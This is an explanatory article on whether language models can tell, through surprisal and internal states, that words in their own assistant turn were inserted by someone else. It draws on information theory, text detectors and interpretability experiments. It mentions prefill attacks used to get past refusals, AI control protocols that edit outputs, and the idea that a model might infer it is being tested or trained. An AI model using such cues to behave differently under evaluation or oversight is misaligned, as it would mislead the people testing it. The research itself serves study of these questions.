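# Surprise as a sign that a language model did not write its own turn

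## Words a model did not write in its own turn

Large language models are neural networks that predict text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. An assistant writes its reply a small piece at a time, and before each piece the network processes the whole conversation so far, including the assistant's own words. Those words are part of a written transcript, and whoever controls the transcript can alter them. A developer can write the opening of an answer for the model to finish, a researcher can replace one of its earlier replies, and an attacker can make it look as though the model has already agreed to something it would normally refuse. The model often gives these inserted words a low probability, which raises the question of whether it could use that to tell that it did not write them.

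### How a model rereads a conversation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, the network computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software outside the network then picks one, usually by sampling, which is a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the string and runs the network again on the longer string, repeating this for each token in the answer.

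In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) stress the difference between the loop in which a model generates text and the way it trains, which is also called next-token prediction. In training, the text already exists, and the model predicts each token from the actual tokens before it, even where it would have chosen different ones. A model that encounters someone else's words in its own turn is in much the same position, because the next token comes from outside and the model's predictions aren't used.

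A chat is one long document. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, format the conversation as a dialogue with alternating turns, put the user's request in the user's turn, and have the model complete the next one, the assistant turn. The label on that turn is also just text, and it doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the words under it.

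A language model keeps no private memory of having written its earlier replies. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout a conversation, so its only record of its last reply is the transcript. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to Claude is stateless by default, so the developer's program has to send the full history with each request, including Claude's own replies. According to the same page, developers may also write earlier assistant messages themselves. A feature now in beta lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation between requests for a few minutes at a time, but the model still works from a transcript.

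The software that runs a language model keeps a cache so that the network doesn't have to reread the whole text for each new token. At each layer of the network, the cache stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the network uses when it processes later tokens. Apart from rounding, these are the same numbers the network would compute by reading the tokens afresh, so a reply the model produced and an identical reply that somebody pasted in result in the same cache. Any sign that the model didn't write a reply must therefore come from which words the reply contains and how they fit with what came before.

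The cache holds traces of what the model was about to say, which can help it detect words it did not write. The blogger kindgracekind worked through an example in October 2025. A model has written "You're absolutely" and is about to write "right", but someone inserts "wrong" instead. While the network processed "absolutely", its layers were already building towards "right", and some of that work survives in the keys and values. When the model processes "wrong", it can therefore have access to both the expectation and the actual word. However, some information is lost when the layers' work becomes keys and values, and nothing flows back from the last step, where the network's output turns into probabilities and the software draws a token. The model has no record of the draw and only receives the resulting token as its next input.

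### Where foreign words get in

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tamper with a model's side of the conversation in three places. They ask harmless questions about preferences, so that a model's objection to harmful content isn't mistaken for recognition of the tampering. For example, when asked to choose between indie games and blockbuster games, Claude Opus 4.5 normally picks indie games.

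The researchers can write roughly the first 25 words of the model's reply, in praise of blockbusters, and stop mid-sentence so that the model has to continue from there. Many models reason in a separate block before they answer, and the researchers can fill that block with thoughts that favour blockbusters, again stopping mid-sentence. Some commercial models don't allow this, so for those the researchers open an imitation block in the visible reply. They can also make up a whole earlier turn in which the model chose blockbusters, then add a new user message asking for one final answer.

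Inserted text is usually called a prefill. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for an assistant message that a developer places last in a request so that Claude continues from it. In one of its examples, a multiple-choice question is followed by the prefill "The answer is (", which leaves the model little to write except the letter. Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept these prefills. Newer models return an error, though developers can still write the earlier assistant turns in the conversation. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the person running it controls every token.

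That control can go down to single words. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), each time the model generates "the", a program replaces it with an unrelated word, which goes back into the model as input. When the unrelated word was "canoe", Google's Gemma 4 31B answered a question about the capital of Australia with "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra."

Suppose a user asks how often to water a pot of basil. The model writes "Water it when the top of the soil feels" and gives "dry" a far higher probability than any other word as the next one. The software samples "dry", but before the word goes back into the network, someone replaces it with "trombone". The model then has to continue from "Water it when the top of the soil feels trombone". It might carry on as though nothing were wrong, with "and let the pot drain afterwards", correct itself with "sorry, dry", or remark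 that it wouldn't have used that word. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it just before reading it. It would have been tiny for "dry" and is very large for "trombone".

People insert text into a model's turn, often for routine reasons such as getting an answer in a fixed format. Safety researchers rely on it more heavily. They start a model partway through some misdeed to see whether it will continue, and in AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a model that its developers don't trust, a protocol may routinely edit or replace the model's output. Attackers use prefills to get past refusals. If a model can tell that the words aren't its own, a test that relies on them may measure how the model responds to someone else's text rather than what it would do by itself.

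### On-policy text, off-policy text and the stages of training

Researchers call text on-policy if the model itself sampled it in the context where it appears, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

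The same words can be on-policy in one context and off-policy in another. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked a model to describe haggis and kept the opening words of its answer, "Haggis is". Those words are on-policy as a reply to that request. The researchers then placed them at the start of the answer to a vaguer request, to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. There the words are off-policy, even though the model had produced them earlier, because it did not sample them in reply to this request and might well have chosen another food.

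Most off-policy text is ordinary. It includes users' messages, search results, and the files a model opens while it works. Inserted text differs only in that it is labeled as the model's own.

The terms also apply to training, where the model may or may not have written the text it learns from. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and web pages. The resulting base model can already act as a crude assistant if its input looks like a conversation with one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to predict example answers, token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The scorer may be another model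 that has learned people's preferences or, in the recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, a fixed program that checks the answer against rules.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a model. The base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on a much smaller amount of selected material. The version that reasons before it answers then went through SFT, DPO and RL, in that order. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, producing the base model took about 47 days and the later stages took about nine. The institute also published saved copies of the model from the intermediate stages, so outsiders can ask it the same question before and after each kind of training.

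Pretraining is off-policy. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that the model is never trained on the consequences of its own outputs at that stage, so it gains nothing by recognising them. They also count SFT and DPO as off-policy. In RL, the model learns from what it has just sampled. Unlike pretraining, later training typically updates the model only on the assistant's words, with the user's words as context.

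### The argument in five premises

People suggested informally that surprise might reveal an inserted passage before researchers set out to measure it. In *Florian Dietz's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Dietz asked whether a model can tell when the words in its assistant turn don't match what it would have produced, and whether it might infer from this that it is in training. One commenter called this straightforward: "just detect if perplexity is too high". (Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a passage.) The commenter then sounded less sure, saying that models probably can detect it, since prediction is what they do, but that it wasn't clear whether, or how much, they notice their past prediction errors while predicting further tokens.

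Words inserted into a model's turn stay foreign to it if they serve only as input, but if developers train the model to imitate them, they soon become words it might plausibly produce.

Any success a model has at spotting insertions might also be explained without surprise. As kindgracekind noted, the model could notice a shift in style or opinion, as a reader does when the author changes in a comment thread. That would work equally well on a conversation between two strangers. Surprise at one's own turn is a different mechanism, which kindgracekind called the "expectation-result flow" in a follow-up post. While a model generates, every token comes from its own predictions, so expectation and result keep agreeing, and an insertion breaks that agreement.

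The argument has five premises. The first three would be enough to show that a model reacts to odd words in its turn. Showing that the model can tell it didn't write those words requires all five.

1. Inserted text is usually more surprising to the model than its own text. "Trombone" makes this look easier than it is. Had the intruder written "light" in place of "dry", which is sensible advice for many potted plants, the model might have given that word a fair chance as well.

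2. The model registers the surprise. Anyone who has the model's probabilities can work out a token's surprisal afterwards. The premise is that the network does something equivalent for itself, so that its internal state after "trombone" differs from its state after "dry" in a way that follows how improbable the word was.

3. What the model registers reaches its behaviour or its verdict. It could show up as implicit recognition, a difference in how the model processes or continues the text, with no statement about who wrote it. The model might become less sure of its next words, for instance, or drift back to indie games without comment. Or it could show up in an explicit verdict, the model's answer when someone asks whether it wrote the passage.

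4. The signal points to authorship and not to oddness in general. Misprints in a web page are surprising too, and so is a user who changes the subject. Sampling is a random draw, so now and then a model will surprise itself. "This is strange" has to be separable from "this is not mine".

5. Training gives the model reason to make the connection. A network can carry a quantity that it never uses for a particular purpose. For surprise in the assistant turn to come to mean a foreign author, there has to have been some stage at which treating it that way made the model's predictions better or its answers score higher. Pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL put very different mixtures of the model's own words and other people's into that turn, and they need not all push in the same direction.

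## What surprisal can show about who wrote a text

The probabilities a model gives to each possible next token are enough to calculate whether inserted text should surprise it more than its own text does, without looking inside the network.

### Surprisal, entropy and excess surprisal

The surprisal of a token x is S(x) = −ln p(x), where p(x) is the model's probability for it. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 1/2 has 0.69 nats, and one with probability one in a million has 13.8 nats. Token probabilities multiply along a passage, so the passage's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

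Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token when that token is sampled from the model's own probabilities: H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), summed over the vocabulary. It measures how uncertain the prediction is, whichever token comes next. Excess surprisal is the token's surprisal minus the entropy, S(x) − H(p). Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, which one can think of as the number of equally likely options that would give the same average surprisal.

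The temperature setting in sampling software sharpens the model's probabilities when it is below 1, flattens them when it is above 1, and leaves them unchanged at exactly 1. By the definition of entropy, the surprisal of a draw at temperature 1 averages H(p). Text that a model samples at temperature 1 therefore has an expected excess surprisal of zero at every position, whatever came before.

If someone else chooses the token, with probabilities q, the expected surprisal under the model is −Σ q(x) ln p(x), which equals H(q) + KL(q‖p). H(q) measures how unpredictable the writer is. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over the writer's choices. It is the surprisal added by predicting with p when the writer follows q, and it is zero if q and p are the same and positive otherwise. The expected excess is H(q) − H(p) + KL(q‖p). The divergence raises the excess,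 but a writer who is more predictable than the model lowers it, and the total can be negative.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three words, "dry", "light" and "dusty", and always gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats, and the model's entropy is 0.80. Another writer who picks "dry" 20% of the time, "light" 30% and "dusty" 50% averages 1.71 nats under this model, which exceeds the entropy by 0.90. This excess is the writer's own entropy (1.03) plus the divergence from the model (0.68), minus the model's entropy; the figures are rounded. A writer who always picks "dry" averages only 0.36, an excess of minus 0.45, so text by another writer can be less surprising than the model's own if it keeps to words the model rates as likely.

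A writer's average surprisal can equal the model's even when their word choices differ. Someone who picks "dry" 77% of the time, "dusty" 23% and never "light" averages 0.80 nats, as the model does, so the difference is zero.

| Who picks the words | dry / light / dusty | Average surprisal | Average excess | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, temperature 1 | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
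| The stranger | 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.50 | 1.71 | +0.90 | 0.68 |
| Always "dry" | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.36 | −0.45 | 0.36 |
| Never "light" | 0.77 / 0 / 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| The model, temperature 2 | 0.52 / 0.28 / 0.20 | 1.09 | +0.29 | 0.08 |

### How much text it takes

A single word is weak evidence of who wrote it. The surprisal of the toy model's own words has a standard deviation of 0.70 nats, so the stranger's excess of 0.90 nats is only 1.3 standard deviations, and the model itself writes "dusty" one time in ten. A judge who knows both sets of probabilities and considers both writers equally likely beforehand does best by attributing every "dry" to the model and every "light" or "dusty" to the stranger, but is still wrong a quarter of the time. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the general rule: with even prior odds, the smallest achievable error is half the overlap between the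 two distributions.

Averaging over ten words reduces the standard deviation to 0.70/√10, or 0.22, which puts the stranger four standard deviations from the mean. The ideal judge now errs about 3% of the time.

Real models don't face the same choice over and over, since each word changes the odds for the next one. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average surprisal of a long text still converges on the average entropy of the model's predictions along the way, if the model wrote the text. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The surprisal of its own passages stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy, while the surprisal of a *Harper's Magazine* article and a ChatGPT text was several standard deviations above it. With only one article and one text from another model, these results illustrate the theorem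 more than they test premise 1.

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) bounds the errors of a test that attributes a text to the model when surprisal and entropy agree to within some tolerance. The chance of a false positive or a false negative shrinks exponentially with the text's length, provided the other writers differ enough from the model. Halving the tolerance requires about four times as much text for the same error bound.

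The proviso about other writers matters because another writer's text may become less surprising as it goes on. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B answer a question in character, as a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then ran the same answers through the model under a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant and recorded each token's surprisal. Over the first 20 tokens, the average was two to three times as high as under the matching character instruction, but the gap had narrowed considerably by token 80. Once the context contains enough text in a character's voice, more of it is less surprising. The evidence of another author therefore tends to be near the start of an insertion, and doubling the insertion's length may add much less evidence than the theorems suggest.

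### When human writing is no surprise

For a base model, premise 1 can fail. Pretraining trains the model to have low surprisal on human text, but not on its own long samples. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave base models with up to 72 billion weights the openings of Wikipedia passages, short stories and programming solutions, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. On the human continuations, the models' average surprisal per token stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. On their own continuations, the entropy rose, and at temperature 1 the entropy is the average surprisal. The models' average surprisal was therefore higher on their own long texts than on human ones.

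*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported such a climb in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The usual explanation is that the model occasionally samples a rare token, which creates a context that was rare in training, so its predictions spread out and more odd tokens follow. Larger models do little better on prose. Under the kind of trend Cao and colleagues fitted, cutting the mismatch tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

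Developers' practical remedies are to lower the temperature, have the sampler ignore unlikely tokens, or tune the model on instructions. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, like ignoring unlikely tokens, reduces entropy and raises the surprisal of human text, and that the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. A chat assistant normally writes its turn under these conditions, so premise 1 is much better supported for an assistant than for its base model.

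### A likelihood ratio needs a rival

Averaging surprisal over more text will not expose the writer who never uses "light", because that writer's excess surprisal is zero. Comparing the text's probability under the model, p, with its probability under the suspect, q, does work. The log-likelihood ratio is ln q(text) − ln p(text), and a positive value favors the suspect. A single "light" makes the ratio minus infinity, which rules out this suspect. Ten words by the suspect raise the ratio by 2.6 nats on average, which multiplies the odds against the model by about 14.

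By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no test with the same rate of false alarms catches more true cases than one based on this ratio. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) applies the lemma to machine-written text. The KL column in the table gives the ratio's average growth per word. If one error rate is held fixed, the other falls roughly as exp(−n·KL) for a text of n tokens (*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, 2020). For the original stranger, ten words add 6.8 nats on average, a factor of about 860.

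How strongly a likelihood ratio of 860 suggests tampering depends on how common tampering is. Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratio by the odds that held before anyone read the text, so if someone tampers with one assistant turn in a thousand, the odds of tampering are still slightly below even. Schnell makes the same point about essays. If only 1% are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine essays, only about 16% of the essays it flags are machine-written.

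The larger difficulty for a model reading its own turn is that it has access to p but not to q, the distribution the foreign words came from. Those words could come from a developer's template, an attacker, or another model. Even "a human" isn't specific enough, since, as Schnell points out, a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft are hardly samples from one source. Radvand and colleagues offer one test for when they can list the candidate models and another for when they can't. With a list, they pick the model under which the text has the lowest surprisal, and they need only assume that the candidates' predictions differ. Without a list, they compare surprisal with entropy, which requires the stronger assumption that a foreign writer's average surprisal won't happen to match the model's entropy. The writer without "light" violates that assumption.

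A network might get around this by using a stand-in for the rival author. G. had Llama 3.1 70B take on 22 characters and asked it, in character, whether it had written a short summary. For characters far from the Assistant, the default character that training gives the model, "yes" answers correlated with how much less uncertain the model was when reading the summary in character than when reading it as the Assistant. These characters included the pirate and the dragon. G. also tried 22 other characters as the reference in the Assistant's place, and the Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. G. interprets this as a rough likelihood-ratio test with the Assistant as the other possible author. The evidence is correlational, though, and G. found no reference that worked when the model was playing the Assistant, which is the case that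 matters for an ordinary assistant turn.

### How outside detectors handle the missing rival

People who build detectors of machine-written text have the same problem, because nobody knows the true distribution of human prose either. Koike and colleagues sort many detection methods into two approaches, one that generates variants of the text and one that uses a second source of probabilities.

DetectGPT, from 2023, compares a passage with slight rewrites of it. According to *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a separate program makes around a hundred rewrites, changing perhaps 15% of the tokens in each, and the suspected model calculates how probable each version is. If the original is clearly more probable than its rewrites, the model probably wrote it. Human text tends not to show this difference.

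Fast-DetectGPT skips the rewriting and compares each token with others the model could have put in its place. When the same model supplies the alternatives and does the scoring, the score is the total excess surprisal with its sign reversed, divided by its standard deviation. This is close to the quantity a network would need to compute about its own turn. Bao and colleagues tested five models, each scoring its own passages mixed with human ones. They measured the probability that a random machine passage outscores a random human one, so guessing would give 0.5. Average log-probability alone got 0.87, entropy alone got 0.50, and Fast-DetectGPT, which combines the two, got 0.99.

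Machine passages score around 3 in these tests and human passages around 0, although a plain sample at temperature 1, scored with the probabilities that produced it, should average 0. The machine passages must therefore have been more predictable than a plain sample. That happens if the sampler leaves out unlikely words, or if one model scores another's text. The human passages were about as surprising as the scoring model predicted. So this test identified machine text by its lack of surprise, whereas an assistant looking for a human's words in its own turn would be looking for too much surprise.

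*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector designed around the "capybara problem." If someone asks ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the reply fits the request but looks bizarre without it, so a detector that relies on raw surprisal classifies it as human-written. Binoculars uses two closely related models. It divides the text's average surprisal under one of them by how surprising the models' predictions for that text are to each other. Strange subject matter raises both numbers. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well under the cutoff of 0.901 for machine text. Across several kinds of document, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's samples while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

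More recent detectors build the comparison from samples. *Triospect* (2026) fits one probability curve to measurements of known human texts and another to known machine texts, then checks which curve makes a new text more likely, adjusting for how common each kind is. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) computes a likelihood ratio from a network's internal activations and uses a separate set of human texts to limit false alarms. Both still depend on the samples resembling the texts they later judge. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of essays by non-native speakers of English, because they mistook predictable prose for machine prose. When ChatGPT made the essays more surprising by enriching their vocabulary, the figure dropped to 12%.

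Unlike these detectors, a model checking whether it wrote its own turn can see the user's request, so it avoids the capybara problem of judging text without its prompt. It can also use its own probabilities. However, it has no second model or labeled collection of other people's text to compare against.

### Two identical transcripts

Suppose two copies of one model receive the question about watering basil. The first copy samples the reply "Water it when the top of the soil feels dry", and somebody pastes the same sentence in as the second copy's reply. Pasted and sampled words leave the same cache, so when somebody asks the copies whether they wrote the sentence, both give the same probability to "yes". Whenever they give the same answer, one of them is wrong.

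Nothing in either network could show which copy wrote the text. A model has no memory of having spoken, so it can only infer from the words and their context whether it was likely the speaker. This applies to every cue, not only surprisal. The model may have stored an intention to recommend watering when the soil is dry, and text that clashed with that intention would be good evidence of tampering. But the second copy formed the same intention from the same question, so the intention can't distinguish the two. No test can detect an intruder who always inserts what the model would have sampled, because the divergence is then zero.

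There are exceptions, and in each of them something besides the visible words differs. One arises because some systems delete a model's reasoning block once the answer is complete. Suppose the model worked out in that block that the basil stands in a small clay pot on a hot balcony, and therefore answered "twice a day". When the model later rereads its answer without the reasoning, "twice a day" may look like something inserted that it wouldn't have written.

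Formatting can also leave traces. A model may spell out a word in pieces that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, wouldn't choose for the finished word. Pasted text that has gone through the tokenizer can therefore have different tokens from sampled text that looks identical on screen. Radvand and colleagues have to assume that each text can be split into tokens in only one way before they can compare two models. A missing marker, or a reply without its usual reasoning block, would be a cruder sign that the model didn't write the text.

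The last exception is direct interference with the network. Researchers can steer a model, which means adding something to its activations while it runs, or they can overwrite its cache. Asvin G. and Lindsey left a conversation's text unchanged but replaced the cached keys and values for the user's question with those computed from a different question. This changed Llama 3.1 70B's answer about whether someone else had written the start of its reply. Ordinary users, and developers who only send text, can't do this.

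### Four hard cases

Famous passages have almost no surprisal even when the model didn't write them. For an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, Mudireddy and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's entropy averaged 0.08 nats per token, and the actual surprisal was several standard deviations below even that. A test that looks only for high surprisal would accept the excerpt as the model's own, while a test for departures in either direction would correctly reject it. Even if the model gave each token of the book a 99% probability, it would be likely to stray from the text within about 100 tokens when sampling. The detector Binoculars classified three of eleven famous texts, including the US Constitution, as machine-written. Koike and colleagues explain that the ideal statistic for detecting a model's output is also the ideal one for detecting text it was trained on. When G. asked Llama 3.1 70B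 directly, it denied writing well-known passages, so its answer can't depend on low surprisal alone.

Text from a sibling, such as an earlier version of the same assistant, is hard to tell from the model's own because the divergence is small. If each token contributes 0.01 nats, it takes about 680 tokens to gather as much evidence as ten words gave in the toy example of a stranger. Binoculars relies on this kind of resemblance. It uses two small Falcon models but recognizes text from ChatGPT, and Hans and colleagues suggest this is because modern models share much of their design and training data. The resemblance has limits, since the ChatGPT text did stand out to Llama 3.1 8B.

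A high temperature makes the model's own text look like someone else's. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. In the toy model, temperature 2 turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the average excess surprisal rises from zero to 0.29. After 100 words, the excess reaches four standard deviations, which is as strong a sign of another writer as ten words from the stranger. At temperature 0.5, the average excess is minus 0.32. The sampler is outside the network, which doesn't receive the temperature setting, so the network would have to infer from the text how much surprise is normal. G. found that Llama 3.1 70B stopped saying it had written its own summaries at temperatures of 2.5 and above.

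An inserted reply may be the model's own answer to a different question, such as one beginning "Haggis is" after a request to think of any food. Its words are familiar but in the wrong place. If the model would have named haggis there one time in a hundred, the first word has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, and the rest may be as ordinary as anything else the model writes about haggis. If each token in a 300-token reply has the toy model's standard deviation of 0.70, the total varies by about 12 nats by chance, which is too much for the 4.6 to stand out. To catch this insertion, a model would have to register the surprise at the first word and still have some trace of it 300 tokens later.

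## How models register surprise and respond to their own text

A network processes a reply token by token. If it registers surprise when it reaches "Haggis", it can keep a trace of that surprise for later, without needing the reply's total surprisal.

### How a network can find out that a token was unlikely

A network builds a state for each token it reads, a long list of numbers that its layers revise one after another. Llama 3.1 70B, which Asvin G. and Lindsey used for most of their experiments, has 80 layers. In the early layers, a token's state holds little more than which token it is, and by the last layer it holds a prediction of the next one. In "Water it when the top of the soil feels trombone", the prediction of "dry" is therefore in the state for "feels", and the word "trombone" is in its own state. To register the surprise, the network has to combine information from both states.

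Only attention moves information from one token's state to another's. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the standard computation. In each layer, an attention head makes a query from the current token's state and compares it with keys made from the states of that token and all earlier ones. It then adds a weighted mix of the corresponding values to the current state. Information therefore moves only forward through the text, and each move from one token to another takes a layer because the head reads the states left by the layer below.

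Suppose the state for "feels" settles on "dry" as its prediction by layer 50. An attention head in layer 51 can bring that prediction to "trombone", which leaves about 30 layers to act on the mismatch. If the state settled only in layer 80, the last layer, no other token could use it. Predictions form gradually, though. Liang and colleagues explain that the network's last step, which turns a state into probabilities, also works on a state from an earlier layer and gives a provisional prediction. Earlier predictions are rougher, but waiting for a better one leaves fewer layers to use the result of the comparison.

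The network could also recompute the prediction instead of using the stored one. While processing "trombone", its attention heads can look back at "the top of the soil feels" and infer that a word such as "dry" or "damp" belonged there. A crude check needs only a layer or two, since "feels trombone" is a rare pair of words. A careful check would repeat much of the work behind the original prediction, in layers that the network also needs for predicting the next word.

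Looking up the stored prediction and recomputing it should give similar results, because the stored prediction comes from the earlier words. Finding out which one a model uses requires interfering with the cache, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did when they tested what the model relies on in its answers about authorship. Both methods also work outside the assistant turn, because the network makes a prediction at every token. It can register a typo in a user's message in the same way as a word that someone inserted into its reply.

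### Surprise in the network's internal states

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs of surprise at layer 21 of Llama 3.1 70B. They sorted the states of many tokens into bins by how surprising each token had been, then averaged the states in each bin. The averages formed a curve ordered from least to most surprising, both in the base model reading web text and in the instruction-tuned model processing its own replies. They got similar curves when they sorted by other quantities, including excess surprisal, the surprisal of the previous token, and a running average of entropy.

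A state at layer 21 can use only the first 20 layers' processing of earlier tokens, so this is at best surprisal relative to a rough prediction. It may also partly reflect word rarity. Rare words are more surprising on average, so a network that recorded only how rare each word is would also produce an ordered curve.

The curve for the previous token suggests that some of the trace lasts at least one more token, and a running average could make it last much longer. In a companion paper, G. pushed the model's states in a direction associated with its upcoming uncertainty, and this changed its answers about whether it had written a text. About 90% of that effect came from the part of the direction that overlapped with a running average of entropy over the preceding text.

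The curves also depend on whose text the model is processing. On web text, the tuned model's curves pointed in similar directions to the base model's. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.33 and 0.74 for every quantity except the entropy of the prediction for the current token, one of the two components of excess surprisal. On the tuned model's own replies, the similarity to the base model's directions was negative for every quantity, from −0.06 to −0.38.

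The chat format alone could have caused this, so the researchers kept the tuned model and the format the same and changed only the assistant's turns, using either Llama's own replies or replies from a small Qwen model. The two sets of directions were still nearly unrelated. This is the paper's most direct internal sign of authorship, because only the words in the assistant's turns changed. However, a model with 3 billion weights writes differently from one with 70 billion in many ways, so replies from a more similar model would be a harder test. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the curves keep their shape when they change direction. On a scale where 1 means the same shape, the main text gives values of 0.2 to 0.5 for the base model against the tuned model's own replies, while an appendix gives at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities.

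### What an unlikely word does to the next prediction

To test whether an internal trace of surprise affects what a model does next, Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed text and measured how uncertain the model then became. They first recorded the entropy, H, of the model's prediction for the next token. They then appended a token from one of 20 places in that prediction's ranking, from the most likely token down to much less likely ones, and recorded the entropy of the following prediction, H′. Because the preceding text stays the same, any difference in H′ between these tokens comes from the added token.

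They did this with the tuned model at the start of its answers to 20 questions, with the tuned model on 50 passages of web text, and with the base model on the same passages. The results fell roughly on a line:

ΔH/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

Here ΔH is the change in entropy, H′ − H, S is the surprisal of the added token, and (S − H)/H is excess surprisal as a share of the entropy. The sensitivity, a, and the intercept, β, come from fitting the line. The sensitivity was about the same in all three conditions. The intercept was close to zero on web text for both models and strongly negative in chat.

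Multiplying through by H gives H′ ≈ aS + (1 − a + β)H. If β is zero, the new entropy is a weighted average of the old entropy and the surprisal of the latest word. In effect, the model treats the text ahead as about as hard to predict as the text it has just read. A model can learn this from pretraining alone, since an odd word on a web page often means that more odd words will follow. That would explain why the base model does it too.

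If β is negative, the entropy falls even when the added word is exactly as surprising as expected. The table shows this for a prediction with an entropy of 2 nats, using the made-up values a = 0.3 and β = −0.5.

| Surprisal of the added word | How likely the word was | New entropy if β = 0 | New entropy if β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 in 5 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 in 7 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 2.90 | 1.90 |
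| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 4.40 | 3.40 |

With these numbers, the chat model becomes less certain only if the added word had a surprisal above about 5.3 nats, meaning a probability below about 1 in 200. A mildly surprising word would still leave the model more certain than before, but less certain than one of its own most likely words would.

The negative intercept may have little to do with chat. All the chat measurements came from the first token of an answer, where the reply could begin in many ways. Once a reply has begun, the next words are usually easier to guess, whoever wrote the first one. The web contexts came from running text, where this effect is weaker. Repeating the measurement in the middle of the model's answers would show how much of the drop comes from position.

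The formula also predicts that if β is zero, a model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, should stay level as it generates text at temperature 1, fall at lower temperatures and rise at higher ones. Asvin G. and Lindsey saw this pattern when the base model continued web text at different temperatures, but Cao and colleagues found that entropy rose even at temperature 1.

### Steering with surprise and steering with entropy

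The researchers then tested whether the internal trace of surprise causes these changes. They moved the model's states, in layers 0 to 39, halfway from the overall average toward the average for each surprise bin. Moving toward the low-surprise bins made the next prediction more certain, and toward the high-surprise bins less certain. The prediction's entropy changed by roughly as much as it differed between the bins. Simply damaging the states would be unlikely to cause both increases and decreases in certainty.

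Steering with the curve for the model's own entropy had almost no effect. The bins ran from 0 to 0.93 nats, but steering across the whole range changed the output's entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text.

Entropy summarizes a prediction, which the network makes by giving every token a score. A state that determines those scores will usually also reveal how spread out they are, even if the network doesn't use that information. In that case, changing the direction that tracks the model's uncertainty wouldn't change the uncertainty itself. Surprisal, by contrast, concerns a word that has already arrived, so the network can use it as an input to the next prediction.

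The entropy test, however, changed only layers 4 to 20, while the surprise test went up to layer 39, so later layers may have recomputed whatever the entropy test altered. The entropy test moved the states three times as far relative to each bin's distance from the average, so a weak push doesn't explain the difference in results.

How surprise gets from the middle layers to the output is still unknown, as Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge. One candidate is a small group of units in the last layer called entropy neurons. They have large weights and help set the model's confidence, but hardly change the tokens' scores relative to each other. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with their tuned versions and reports that the two have mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so these neurons can't explain why tuned models are more confident. They could still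 be part of the response to surprise that both kinds of model share, but the extra drop in chat would need another explanation.

### How uncertain a model is in its own replies

Those experiments concern surprise at single words, regardless of who wrote them. To see how models respond to whole passages of their own, Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of models' predictions at each token. They began with conversations on 30 open-ended topics, with a small Qwen model as the user and each of five instruction-tuned models as the assistant. The models' predictions were less uncertain during the assistant's turns than during the user's.

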